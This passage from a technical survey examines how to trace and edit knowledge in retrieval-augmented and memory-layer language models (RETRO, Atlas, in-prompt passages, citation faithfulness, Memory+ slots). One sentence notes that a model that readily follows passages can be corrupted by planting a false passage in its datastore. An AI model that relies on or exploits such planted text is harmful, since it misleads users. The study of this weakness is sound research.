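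BM25 would also make the search easier to explain, because an auditor can list the shared words that put a passage at the top. Nobody can do that for a distance between two BERT vectors. The two searches return quite different passages, with only 17.6% of BM25's top four among the 100 nearest by embedding. However, Doostmohammadi and colleagues tested only perplexity, and a search by shared words may well miss a fact that is worded differently.

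A retrieved passage can contain the same words as a statement without supporting it. One test article, about the 2021 novel *Great Circle*, mentioned the magazine *Publishers Weekly* in its section on reviews. Retrieval made that name much easier to predict, and Borgeaud and colleagues count this as a specific fact that the model extracted from its neighbours. But the neighbours were about the reception of other books. They showed that articles of this kind often cite *Publishers Weekly*, not that the magazine had reviewed *Great Circle*. The trace correctly identifies where the words came from, but an auditor would be wrong to treat it as a citation.

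An auditor has little evidence to work with when the output tokens match no retrieved passage. In the experiment by Norlund and colleagues, retrieval gave no net help in predicting such tokens, so the model's correct predictions there must come mostly from the prompt and the weights.

### What remains in the weights

RETRO's training text and its database come from the same collection. The model learns to predict text with a database available, but the training objective does not penalise it for also memorising that text. As a result, RETRO without its database predicts text about as well as a transformer that never had one (see the "retrieval off" column in the table above).

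Borgeaud and colleagues also converted a finished transformer into a RETRO model. They froze its weights and trained only the new encoder and cross-attention layers. With 3% as many training sequences, the result performed nearly as well as a RETRO trained from scratch. Because the original weights didn't change, they still store every fact the transformer had learned.

Some evidence suggests that training with retrieval can reduce the knowledge stored in a model's weights. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (2025) cites 2024 work by Samuel and colleagues in which models trained with retrieval acquired less world knowledge but better syntax. This need not contradict RETRO's figures, because bits per byte is an average over all text, and better grammar could hide a loss of facts. A proper test with the database turned off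 would use factual questions.

Later versions of RETRO were not designed to remove all knowledge from the weights either. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) reproduced the design with up to 9.5 billion parameters and a database of 330 billion tokens. RETRO's text was much less repetitive than an ordinary GPT model's and moderately more factually accurate. A variant called RETRO++ was 8.6 percentage points more accurate than the original design on the Natural Questions benchmark. *InstructRetro* (2023) scaled RETRO up to 48 billion parameters and then trained it to follow instructions. Many of the instruction datasets came without retrieved passages, and searching the pretraining text could return irrelevant ones, so the model learned to work both with and without retrieval. A model that works well without its database has to keep a good deal of knowledge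 in its weights.

### Trading training text against stored text

More recent studies have measured how much training a database can replace. Most add retrieval to a finished model, so they don't test training a model to use retrieved passages, as RETRO does. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. They then gave each model passages either from its own training text or from text it had never seen.

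For the larger models, retrieving passages from the training text provided 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving new ones. Models evidently can't use everything in the text they trained on, so retrieving it again helps. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) found something similar with a Llama 3.1 model, whose training data probably overlapped with the database. Retrieval improved its results on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, as much as training with 3.56 times the compute would have.

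As with kNN-LM, a benefit from retrieval is not evidence of completeness, because the weights may hold an imperfect copy of everything in the database.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that, above roughly five training tokens per parameter, one token in the database could replace several training tokens, as measured by the probability of the correct answer. They suggest deliberately dividing a corpus into text for training and text for retrieval, much as SILO did for legal reasons. This would give a RETRO-like model a better chance of completeness, though their experiments did not test for leftover knowledge.

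How much retrieval helps depends heavily on the set-up. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) used the same web corpus, DCLM, as a database but with a different search model, and found that plain retrieval did poorly against the baselines while more than doubling the computation at run time. To avoid this extra computation, some researchers train the knowledge into the weights instead. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains a memory in the weights to imitate a teacher network that reads retrieved text. The finished system runs without search, so there are no retrieved passages for an auditor to inspect.

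### RETRO and the five tests

RETRO's entries can be read directly because each one is 128 tokens of ordinary text. The full database has 28 billion keys, so people can check the entries a search returns but could never read them all.

The design is *traceable*, and its list of sources is much shorter than kNN-LM's. At two neighbours per chunk, an input of 2,048 tokens involves 62 passages. The list does not show how much each passage mattered. The attention weights aⱼ give some indication, but they apply to vectors that the encoder has already mixed with the input, and later layers transform the result again.

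Retrieval as a whole clearly affects RETRO's predictions, since switching it off changes them. There is less evidence that any single passage does. Borgeaud and colleagues noted that RETRO answered questions less accurately than a rival system (45.5% against 51.4% on Natural Questions) and suspected that it relied too little on the retrieved text. Checking whether one answer depends on one passage requires a test like those researchers later ran on Atlas.

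RETRO is not *complete*, for the reasons above. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates external stores as the strongest option for tracking sources and recording deletions, and weights as the weakest. RETRO keeps knowledge in both its database and its weights, so a record of deletions covers only the database.

*Editing* the database is easier than in kNN-LM. Each chunk appears in two entries, once as N and once as the continuation of the chunk before it. To change "Paris" to "Lyon", an editor corrects two entries and recomputes one key, with no retraining. Norlund and colleagues found that exact duplicates were common in their data, so an editor may have many copies to correct.

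## Atlas: testing whether an answer comes from the passage or from the weights

Researchers have used Atlas, a question-answering model with up to 11 billion parameters, to test whether an answer came from a particular passage. In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model can learn new tasks from a few examples without holding vast knowledge in its weights. After 64 training examples, Atlas answered 42.4% of Natural Questions correctly, almost 3 points more than PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

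### How Atlas retrieves and reads

Atlas consists of a retriever and a reader. The retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors and ranks the passages by their dot product with the question's vector. The reader pairs each retrieved passage with the question and encodes each pair separately. Its decoder then attends to all the encoded pairs at once as it writes the answer.

RETRO searches with a frozen BERT, while Atlas trains its retriever along with the reader. Nobody labels the useful passages. In perplexity distillation, one of four training objectives that Izacard and colleagues studied, the reader takes the question q with one passage d_k at a time and computes the probability of the correct answer a. The retriever learns to give each passage the score

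p_k = p(a|d_k,q) / Σᵢ p(a|d_i,q)

Suppose the question is which club the footballer Theo Walcott plays for, and the reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 with one passage, 0.15 with a second and 0.05 with a third. The passages' target scores are then 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. If the answer is already in the reader's weights, the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, and each passage gets a score of about one third. The retriever then learns almost nothing about which passage states the fact. Knowledge in the weights also makes it hard for an auditor to tell what a passage contributes.

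### Swapping the index

Izacard and colleagues tested whether a new database would change the model's answers. They collected questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as Walcott's club (Arsenal, then Everton). They fine-tuned Atlas on 248 of these questions with the answers from one year, then tested it on 806 others with a copy of Wikipedia from either year:

| Answers used in fine-tuning | Wikipedia copy | Gave the 2017 answer | Gave the 2020 answer |
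|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7% | 1.5% |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1% | 4.2% |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5% | 60.5% |

Between the first two rows, only the database changed. Most of the answers changed with it, without any retraining.

The second and fourth rows use the same 2020 Wikipedia, but the model fine-tuned on 2017 answers gave the old answer about three times as often as the other model. Fine-tuning evidently changed the weights in a way that favors old answers. The model may have learned the old facts, or it may have learned to pick out older information from the passages, since a 2020 article on Walcott still mentions Arsenal.

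These questions were an easy case for the database. T5, the same kind of reader without retrieval, gave the right 2017 answer only 12.1% of the time after the same fine-tuning, so the weights held little that could compete with the passages. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the weights strongly favor an answer that differs from the passage.

### What reading the passages can show

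Izacard and colleagues also inspected the passages that Atlas retrieved for MMLU, an exam-style test. Accuracy was 55% when none of the passages contained the text of the correct option and 77% when it appeared more than 15 times. This correlation is weak evidence that the passages produced the answers, because a widely known fact appears often in both the passages and the training text, so the weights are more likely to hold it too.

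They then read the passages for 50 questions that Atlas had answered correctly. In 26% of cases, a passage plainly stated everything needed. In 28%, the passages contained nothing obviously helpful, so those answers probably came from the weights or from lucky guesses.

Deleting passages gives better evidence. The Atlas paper estimates that the database contained 2.8% of the test questions more or less word for word. Without the suspect passages, the model's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 55.8%. If every one of those questions had depended on its leaked passage, accuracy could have fallen by 2.8 points. The actual drop of 0.6 points is a net loss of correct answers equal to only about one in five of those questions.

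### Causal mediation in Atlas

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied the harder case, in which Atlas already knows the fact. They asked it for the capital of Sweden and varied the passage:

| Passage | Atlas's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In 1634, Stockholm became the official capital of Sweden. | Stockholm | 84% |
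| Milan has been the capital since 1634. | Stockholm | 51% |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy. | Stockholm | 64% |
| Milan became well-known since 1634. | Stockholm | 67% |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden. | Milan | 95% |
| Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634. | Milan | 98% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, "Stockholm" does not appear in the passage, so the answer must come from the weights. The first row is ambiguous because the passage and the weights give the same answer. The last passage is not about capitals, yet Atlas copied "Milan" from it with more confidence than from any other. A mention of Sweden was apparently enough for Atlas to treat the passage as relevant.

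For the main experiments, they used about 1,250 facts of 27 kinds and kept only those that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a passage. Each passage was a single sentence built from a template, such as "The capital of [subject] is [object]". In the counterfactual version, another object of the same type replaced the true one. They measured the outcome as

Y = log( P(counterfactual answer) / P(true answer) )

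The total effect is how much Y rises when the counterfactual passage replaces the true one. Suppose that with the true passage, the model gives "Stockholm" a probability of 0.84 and "Milan" 0.001, so Y = −6.7. With the counterfactual passage, it gives "Stockholm" 0.01 and "Milan" 0.95, so Y = 4.6. The total effect is then 11.3.

To find where in the network this effect arises, they ran causal tracing. They gave Atlas the true passage but inserted one internal state, at one token and layer, from the counterfactual run. If that changed the probability of "Milan" to 0.2 and "Stockholm" to 0.6, Y would be −1.1 and the indirect effect of that state would be 5.6, half of the total. They inserted feed-forward and attention outputs from six consecutive layers at a time.

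Nearly all the indirect effect was at the object's tokens ("Milan"), with almost none at the subject's or the relation's. Feed-forward layers mattered more than attention, especially in the middle of the network. Farahani and Johansson suggest that these layers translate the copied word into a form the decoder can use, though the experiment shows only that copying depends on them.

A second experiment examined what makes Atlas copy from the passage. The passage now always contained the counterfactual, and some runs added noise to either its subject or its relation words. Comparing runs with and without the noise shows how much those words lead Atlas to give the passage's answer. Subject and relation words mattered about equally, with a statistically significant but tiny difference between them (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was −0.07). Both had their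 effect mainly in early layers, while the object became more important in later ones.

They conclude that Atlas uses two mechanisms. The first checks whether the passage is relevant, using the passage's subject and relation. If it is, the second copies the object. The Swedish examples fit this account and suggest that the relevance check is crude.

The largest reported effect size, a Cohen's d of 0.99, is for the difference in total effect between facts where Atlas switched to the counterfactual answer and facts where it kept its own. Some difference was inevitable, because a switch in the answer is itself a large shift in Y. The distribution of effects over all the facts closely resembles that of the switching group, which is better evidence that Atlas usually copies from the passage.

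The tests used one short passage at a time, whereas Atlas normally combines many. A check with passages from Atlas's own retriever gave similar results for object and subject tokens, but only after passages that mentioned the object or subject more than once were removed.

### How far Atlas is inspectable

The passages are *readable*, and the retriever's ranking makes them *traceable*. They often have a *causal* effect on the answer, even for facts stored in Atlas's weights. *Editing* them requires no retraining, although accuracy was somewhat lower with an updated database than with one that matched the fine-tuning answers (53.1% against 60.5%). A Wikipedia index has 37 million passages. Izacard and colleagues compressed its vectors from 49 gigabytes to 4 with negligible loss of accuracy.

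Atlas is not *complete*, because it can answer some questions without a passage. Farahani and Johansson relied on this to select their facts. Even if someone deletes every passage about Stockholm, Atlas can still name the capital of Sweden.

### Ordinary models with a passage in the prompt

Atlas learned to use retrieved passages during training. Many other systems simply put passages into the prompt of an ordinary model. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, studied this set-up in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), using the 1,209 facts from the GPT-2 XL experiments. GPT-4 wrote a short passage for each fact, with the answer in it exactly once. They compared the models with and without these passages in three ways:

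- **Causal tracing.** On 50 prompts, the indirect effect of Llama 2's feed-forward layers at the subject's last token fell from 0.2 without a passage to 0.0375 with one.
- **Attention contributions.** These measure the size of the vector that attention carries from one token to the last position. In Llama 2, the contribution of the question's subject fell from 9.0 to 5.6, below the 7.1 of the answer word in the passage. In Phi-2 it fell from 72.6 to 10.7, against 20.9 for the answer word.
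- **Attention knockouts.** These block the last position from attending to chosen tokens. With a passage present, blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%.

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the models take a "shortcut" through the passage and use their own memory minimally. All the methods show reduced reliance on the subject, but "minimally" is harder to support. In the causal tracing, the researchers corrupted only the subject when there was no passage, but both the subject and the whole passage when there was one, so the two figures are not quite comparable. The passages were also true, so the model could get the same answer from the passage or from memory. Blocking one source may change little even if the model was using it, because the other is enough.

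The published figures also disagree. Wadhwa and colleagues report that blocking the answer word in the passage lowered the probability by 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2. In a shorter paper by the same team, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) attribute the same two figures to blocking the subject when there is no passage. They also report that the causal-tracing effect fell by a factor of about 10 in Llama 2, compared with 5 in the longer paper. The direction of the changes is the same in both papers, but the sizes are unreliable.

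Both models are small by current standards, and neither team tested instruction-tuned models. Real retrieved text is longer and messier than a few sentences from GPT-4, and it may contain the answer several times or not at all.

### When newer models follow the passage

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each model saw one sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. In the first condition, it saw the sentence before answering, and in the second, after giving its own answer. In the third, which used 100 questions, it was told to use its own knowledge and ignore the document. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. For the first two conditions, it lists the least and most popular thirds of the subjects separately.

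| Model | Sentence alone: obscure / popular | After its own answer: obscure / popular | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 51% |

By default, most of these models follow a passage almost regardless of what is stored in their weights. This makes it easier to correct an answer by editing the datastore, but also to corrupt one by planting a false passage there. However, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a passage, so there was often no correct memory for the passage to override. The instruction made the largest difference, so the memory was still available even when the model did not use it.

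Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran similar tests on 31 open models, including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. The wording of the question also had a large effect. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8b, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. Similar filler lowered that share in some other model families.

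Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model, so an auditor can't measure it once and apply the result to every answer. The test has to use the actual prompt, including the passages in it.

According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), whether a fact changes over time or is disputed predicts a model's resistance to a passage better than the fact's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found that how often people edited a subject's Wikidata entry did not predict resistance, but his questions were mostly about things that don't change, such as who directed a film. If the first result holds generally, corrections may be least reliable for changing or disputed facts, which need correcting most often.

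A passage can also affect an answer without being its source. Jeripity Venkata cites Cheng and colleagues (2024), who found that when the prompt contained additional text, even irrelevant text, six models stopped giving the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases. If deleting a passage changes the answer, an auditor should still check whether the passage contained the original answer.

### Citations and facts the model already knows

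Many systems cite a passage for each statement, but a model may answer from memory and then find a passage to match. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if it is correct and the passage also had a causal effect on the statement.

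If a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a passage that says so, it may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have produced the answer from its weights and found the passage afterwards. The output is the same in both cases.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model using the passage gives the right answer with the right citation 95% of the time. If it doesn't know the fact, it might produce the same output without using the passage 5% of the time, by a lucky guess. The output is then 19 times as likely if the model used the passage as if it didn't, so the citation is evidence that the answer came from the passage. But if the model already knows the fact, it might produce the same output from memory 95% of the time too, which makes the output equally likely either way. The citation then still helps a reader check that the statement is true, but it is no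 evidence of where the answer came from.

Changing the passage to "Bonn" and running the model again only partly solves this. If the answer changes to "Bonn", the passage can override the model's memory, which is useful to know before editing the store. But the test doesn't show which source produced "Berlin" when the passage and the memory agreed. Training a model so that its weights don't contain the fact would remove the ambiguity.

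Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer with citations. They appended a short phrase that the model had cited to a different passage and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it had previously judged that passage relevant but not cited it, and 12% of the time when the passage was random.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and stricter scoring. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and correctly cited an article about him. They then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt. Citations switched in this way for about one cited sentence in seven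 on two sets of Wikipedia questions, one in eleven on a third set, and 3% on questions about other web text.

Three search agents were built from the same model by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one dataset. The agents couldn't run their own searches in this test, so the results may not reflect how they normally work.

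These percentages don't measure how many answers came from memory. A citation that moves to the cartoon shows that the model chose it by matching words, but the answer may still have come from the article on Ledger. An answer from memory may also carry a citation that stays in place. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model whose citation moves may simply be following its instructions, because the altered passage does contain the words of the claim.

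*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) provides some evidence about how a model decides internally whether to cite a document. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant one-sentence document, and swapped activations between the two runs. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same entity. The activations at the answer word, where one would expect a faithful citation to originate, were not among the strongest influences.

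They could also change the citations while barely affecting the answers. Amplifying the components involved in citing by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening a stricter selection of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 spurious ones. At least in this model, citing seems partly separate from answering. Citing relies on a shared entity, a test similar to the one that led Atlas to copy "Milan" from a sentence that merely mentioned Sweden.

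## Memory Layers at Scale: millions of learned key-value slots

Unlike the stores of kNN-LM, RETRO and Atlas, a memory layer sits inside the network and holds learned vectors. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) argue that much of what a language model must learn is simple associations, such as a celebrity's birthday or a country's capital. A feed-forward layer can learn these, but it multiplies every input by all its weights, so storing more associations takes more computation. A memory layer stores them in a table and reads only a few entries for each token, so the table can grow to billions of parameters with little extra computation.

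The Meta team designed the layer for efficiency, not inspection. An auditor can still list the entries the model selects, but it is hard to work out what each one means.

### The lookup

A memory layer takes the place of the feed-forward layer in one of the transformer's blocks. At each token position, it computes a query q from the incoming vector x and compares it with a table of N keys. Each key belongs to a slot, which also has a value. The layer then computes

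I = the indices of the k largest entries of Kq

s = softmax(K_I q)

y = s·V_I = Σ sᵢvᵢ, summed over the slots i in I

K and V are the tables of keys and values, and K_I and V_I are the rows for the selected slots. The softmax takes the exponential of each selected score and divides it by the sum of those exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1.

The last line resembles the formula for a feed-forward layer, but the sum covers only k slots out of a million or more. The lookup also resembles attention, except that the keys and values are weights instead of being computed from each input.

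The softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 3.0 and 2.8 give the same weights as −3.0 and −3.2. The layer also always returns k slots, even if none of them matches the query well. A reader can't tell from the weights alone whether the match was good, so a useful trace has to record the raw scores as well.

### Product keys

With a million slots, comparing the query with every key would take a million dot products per token. kNN-LM avoids this with an approximate search index, but it builds the index once, from fixed vectors. The keys of a memory layer change throughout training, so the index would soon be out of date. Berges and colleagues instead use product keys, a method from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019).

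The method arranges the slots in a square grid, so each slot has a row i and a column j. The model learns one half-key for each row and one for each column. The full key of slot (i, j) is row half-key i followed by column half-key j. The model splits the query into two halves, so a slot's score is its row's score plus its column's score.

Suppose there are 16 slots, in four rows and four columns, and the layer should select the best two. The table shows the score of every half-key in brackets and the resulting score of every slot:

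| | Column 1 (1.0) | Column 2 (0.8) | Column 3 (0.1) | Column 4 (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (2.0) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Row 2 (1.5) | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Row 3 (0.3) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Row 4 (−0.5) | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.5 |

The layer takes the two best rows and the two best columns and adds row and column scores only at the four slots where they cross, which gives 3.0, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.3. This avoids computing the whole table. Slots (1,1) and (1,2) have the highest scores. Their weights are e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^2.8) = 0.55 and 1 - 0.55 = 0.45, so the layer returns 0.55 times the first value plus 0.45 times the second.

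This shortcut always finds the highest-scoring slots. Rows 1 and 2 both score higher than row 3, so any slot in row 3 scores lower than the two slots in the same column of rows 1 and 2, and can't be among the best two. The same argument works for columns and for any k. With 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, the layer has 1,048,576 slots but computes only 2,048 half-key scores per query, plus a few sums.

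With product keys, an editor also can't change when the model selects one slot without affecting many others. All the slots in a row or column share a half-key, so changing it alters the keys of 1,024 slots. The editor can still change what a single slot contributes, because every slot has its own value.

### The Memory+ block

Berges and colleagues call their improved version Memory+. It adds a gate, which scales each coordinate of the retrieved vector y by a number that depends on the input:

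output = (y ⊙ silu(xW₁))W₂

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and silu(z) = z·sigmoid(z). Silu is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, so the model can scale what it retrieved down to almost zero.

For a given input, the gate is a fixed vector g, so the output is still a sum with one term per slot:

output = Σ sᵢ·(vᵢ ⊙ g)W₂

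An auditor can therefore calculate exactly how much each slot added to the layer's output. In kNN-LM, a similar calculation gives each neighbour's share of a word's probability, but here it gives each slot's share of an intermediate vector that later layers transform. The gate also depends on the context, so a slot can add quite different vectors in different contexts even though its stored value is the same.

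Memory+ has three memory layers that share one pool of slots. An early layer and a late one may use the same slot for different purposes, so a trace has to record the layer as well as the slot number.

Because the layers share a pool, adding more of them does not enlarge the table. Each one does replace a feed-forward layer, however, and the model eventually suffers for it. The table shows the loss (lower is better) on general text and on the answers to two sets of factual questions:

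| Feed-forward layers replaced | General text | Natural Questions answers | TriviaQA answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 2.11 | 12.13 | 8.34 |
| Layers 4, 12 and 20 | 2.06 | 11.32 | 7.20 |
| Layers 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 and 21 | 2.11 | 11.79 | 7.73 |

With six memory layers, the model predicts general text no better than with one, although it still does better on the factual answers. Berges and colleagues conclude that the model needs both memory layers and feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers evidently do something that memory layers do not do as well. Most of them have to stay, and because they can store facts too, the memory slots may not contain everything the model knows.

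### More slots, more facts

The main comparison is with a mixture-of-experts model, a more common way to add parameters without much extra computation. It splits a feed-forward layer into several large "experts" and sends each token through only some of them. Berges and colleagues trained all their models in the table below on a trillion tokens. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, while PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

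| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 373M, ordinary | 0.4 billion | 2.6 | 17.7 | 67.5 |
| 373M, mixture of experts | 1.8 billion | 4.0 | 19.9 | 68.9 |
| 373M, Memory+ | 1.4 billion | 5.8 | 28.1 | 71.2 |
| 1.3B, ordinary | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| 1.3B, Memory+ with 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| 1.3B, Memory+ with 64 million slots | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |

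The largest model has 128 billion memory parameters. On TriviaQA it comes close to Llama 2 7B, which scored 64.0 after training on twice as many tokens with ten times the computation. The memory model's TriviaQA score is almost double that of the ordinary 1.3B model, but its PIQA score is less than 5 points higher. The gains were smaller with a base model of 8 billion parameters. After a trillion training tokens, adding memory raised its TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2 and slightly lowered its score on one of the two coding tests.

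This pattern suggests that the slots hold facts, but the scores would also rise if the slots took over other work, such as recognising common phrases, and left the remaining feed-forward layers more room for facts. A store-off test could help separate these explanations, but Berges and colleagues did not report one. They describe their evidence on factuality as "high level".

### One fact, hundreds of slots

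*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about where a model stores a new fact. The researchers wanted to teach a trained model new facts without making it forget old ones. Ordinary finetuning continues training on the new text and changes all the weights, including those that store everything else. A memory layer makes it possible to change only a few slots.

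Their model has 1.3 billion parameters and one memory layer, which replaces the feed-forward layer in block 12 of 22. The memory layer has a million slots. For each token, it performs four lookups that select 32 slots each, for a total of 128. The paper gives 1,024 at one point, which doesn't match its own settings.

Changing every slot that the new text uses still causes a lot of forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general vocabulary. To find the ones that are specific to the new fact, Lin and colleagues borrowed TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words that characterise a document. A slot's score is

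(share of all slot readings in this batch that went to the slot) × log( (|B| + 1) / (b + 1) )

Here B is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 0.5% of the readings in the new batch but also appears in 900 of the web batches, while a second slot accounts for only 0.2% but appears in 9. The first slot scores 0.005 × log(1001/901) = 0.0005, and the second scores 0.002 × log(1001/10) = 0.0092. The second slot ranks far higher, even though the new text uses it less.

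The method then trains the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else, including the keys. For their main test, Lin and colleagues took 1,000 facts from TriviaQA and trained on paraphrases of one fact at a time, changing at most 500 slots per batch. They measured forgetting on Natural Questions, which wasn't part of the training:

| Method | Fall in the Natural Questions score |
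|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 89% |
| LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

Sparse memory finetuning learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods, but the comparison isn't quite like for like. Lin and colleagues chose the best optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) for each method, and the sparse method used a different one, SGD, from the others. They report that the sparse method also forgot less when all three methods used AdamW. With SGD, full finetuning forgot less in its gentler runs but also learned less. Its best run on the new facts scored 0.65, against more than 0.7 for the sparse method, and reduced the Natural Questions score to 0.01.

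For inspection, the more important result is that a fact typically involves 100 to 500 slots. Lin and colleagues call these the fact's core set, meaning the slots that the model uses both for every paraphrase of the fact and for the question about it. For the fact that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna, the core set had 169 slots, and training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. For the fact that Walter Hagen was the first US-born winner of golf's British Open, the core set had 193 slots, and the model needed training on 100.

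The fact about Vienna the cat is spread over at least dozens of slots, many of which probably help with other facts too, so we shouldn't expect to find a single slot for it. The core set also doesn't show which slots are necessary. It contains the slots that the sentences have in common, and some of those may respond only to "television series" or to the form of a question.

Lin and colleagues also saw that core slots were often used most around the boundaries of names. This agrees with causal tracing of ordinary models, which found that the last token of the subject matters most. But Lin and colleagues looked at a sample of facts by eye and did not measure the agreement.

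The choice of slots also depends on the scoring formula. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models and compares TF-IDF with a score based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The KL-based score preserved old knowledge better when the training signal was weak, but the best balance between learning and forgetting depended on the task. An auditor therefore can't look up a single definitive set of slots that hold a given fact.

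### What does a single slot respond to?

Even if a fact involves many slots, each slot might still have its own meaning, such as "names of pets" or "golf champions". Evidence for this should be compared with a baseline of ordinary feed-forward units, because they also sometimes respond to recognisable patterns.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compares feed-forward units from several models with the features of sparse autoencoders, which other researchers had trained specifically to be interpretable. In one test, a language model read examples of text that activated a unit, wrote a short description of the pattern, and used the description to predict whether other texts would activate the unit. A score of 1 means every prediction was right.

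| Units tested | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Feed-forward units | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Feed-forward units, ten strongest only | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Feed-forward units in an untrained network | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Sparse autoencoders scored only slightly higher than ordinary units, and an untrained network, which contains no knowledge, scored nearly as high. A score of 0.7 for a memory slot would therefore be very weak evidence that the slot means something.

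In the third row, which counts only the ten strongest units for each token, feed-forward units scored almost as well as the autoencoder's features. Memory layers always select a small number of slots, so they might score well for that reason alone. They would still have one advantage over feed-forward units, because the selected slots account for the memory layer's whole output. In Gemma, the ten strongest feed-forward units account for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, so even a clear description of them leaves out most of what the layer does.

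One of the researchers also read the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly, without knowing where the unit came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of 50 feed-forward units and 35 of 50 autoencoder features. In contrast, the annotators in the study by Geva and colleagues found a pattern in every key they examined. The two studies used different models and instructions, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they show how much such results depend on what an annotator counts as a pattern.

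A search found no studies that apply such tests to the individual slots of a trained memory layer. With existing methods, one could collect the texts that select a slot, describe them, and check the description on new texts, using an untrained memory layer as the baseline. Geva and colleagues also tested whether a key responds to a single word or to a whole context, and their test would work on slots too. They removed the first, the last or a random token from the passages that activated a key most, and measured how much its coefficient changed. In the upper layers, removing the last token had less effect, which suggests that those keys depend on the wider context.

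### Slots that follow the meaning of a word

The closest thing to a systematic test is in *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026), which studies a different kind of memory. It gives each token in the vocabulary its own row of slots. Earlier designs look up a vector using only the token or, as in Engram, a short sequence of words, so "python" may get the same vector in a text about snakes as in one about programming. In MoME, the token determines the row, and the model's activations at that point determine which few slots in it are used. The largest model tested selects 2 of 12 slots and adds their weighted average to the values that attention copies between positions.

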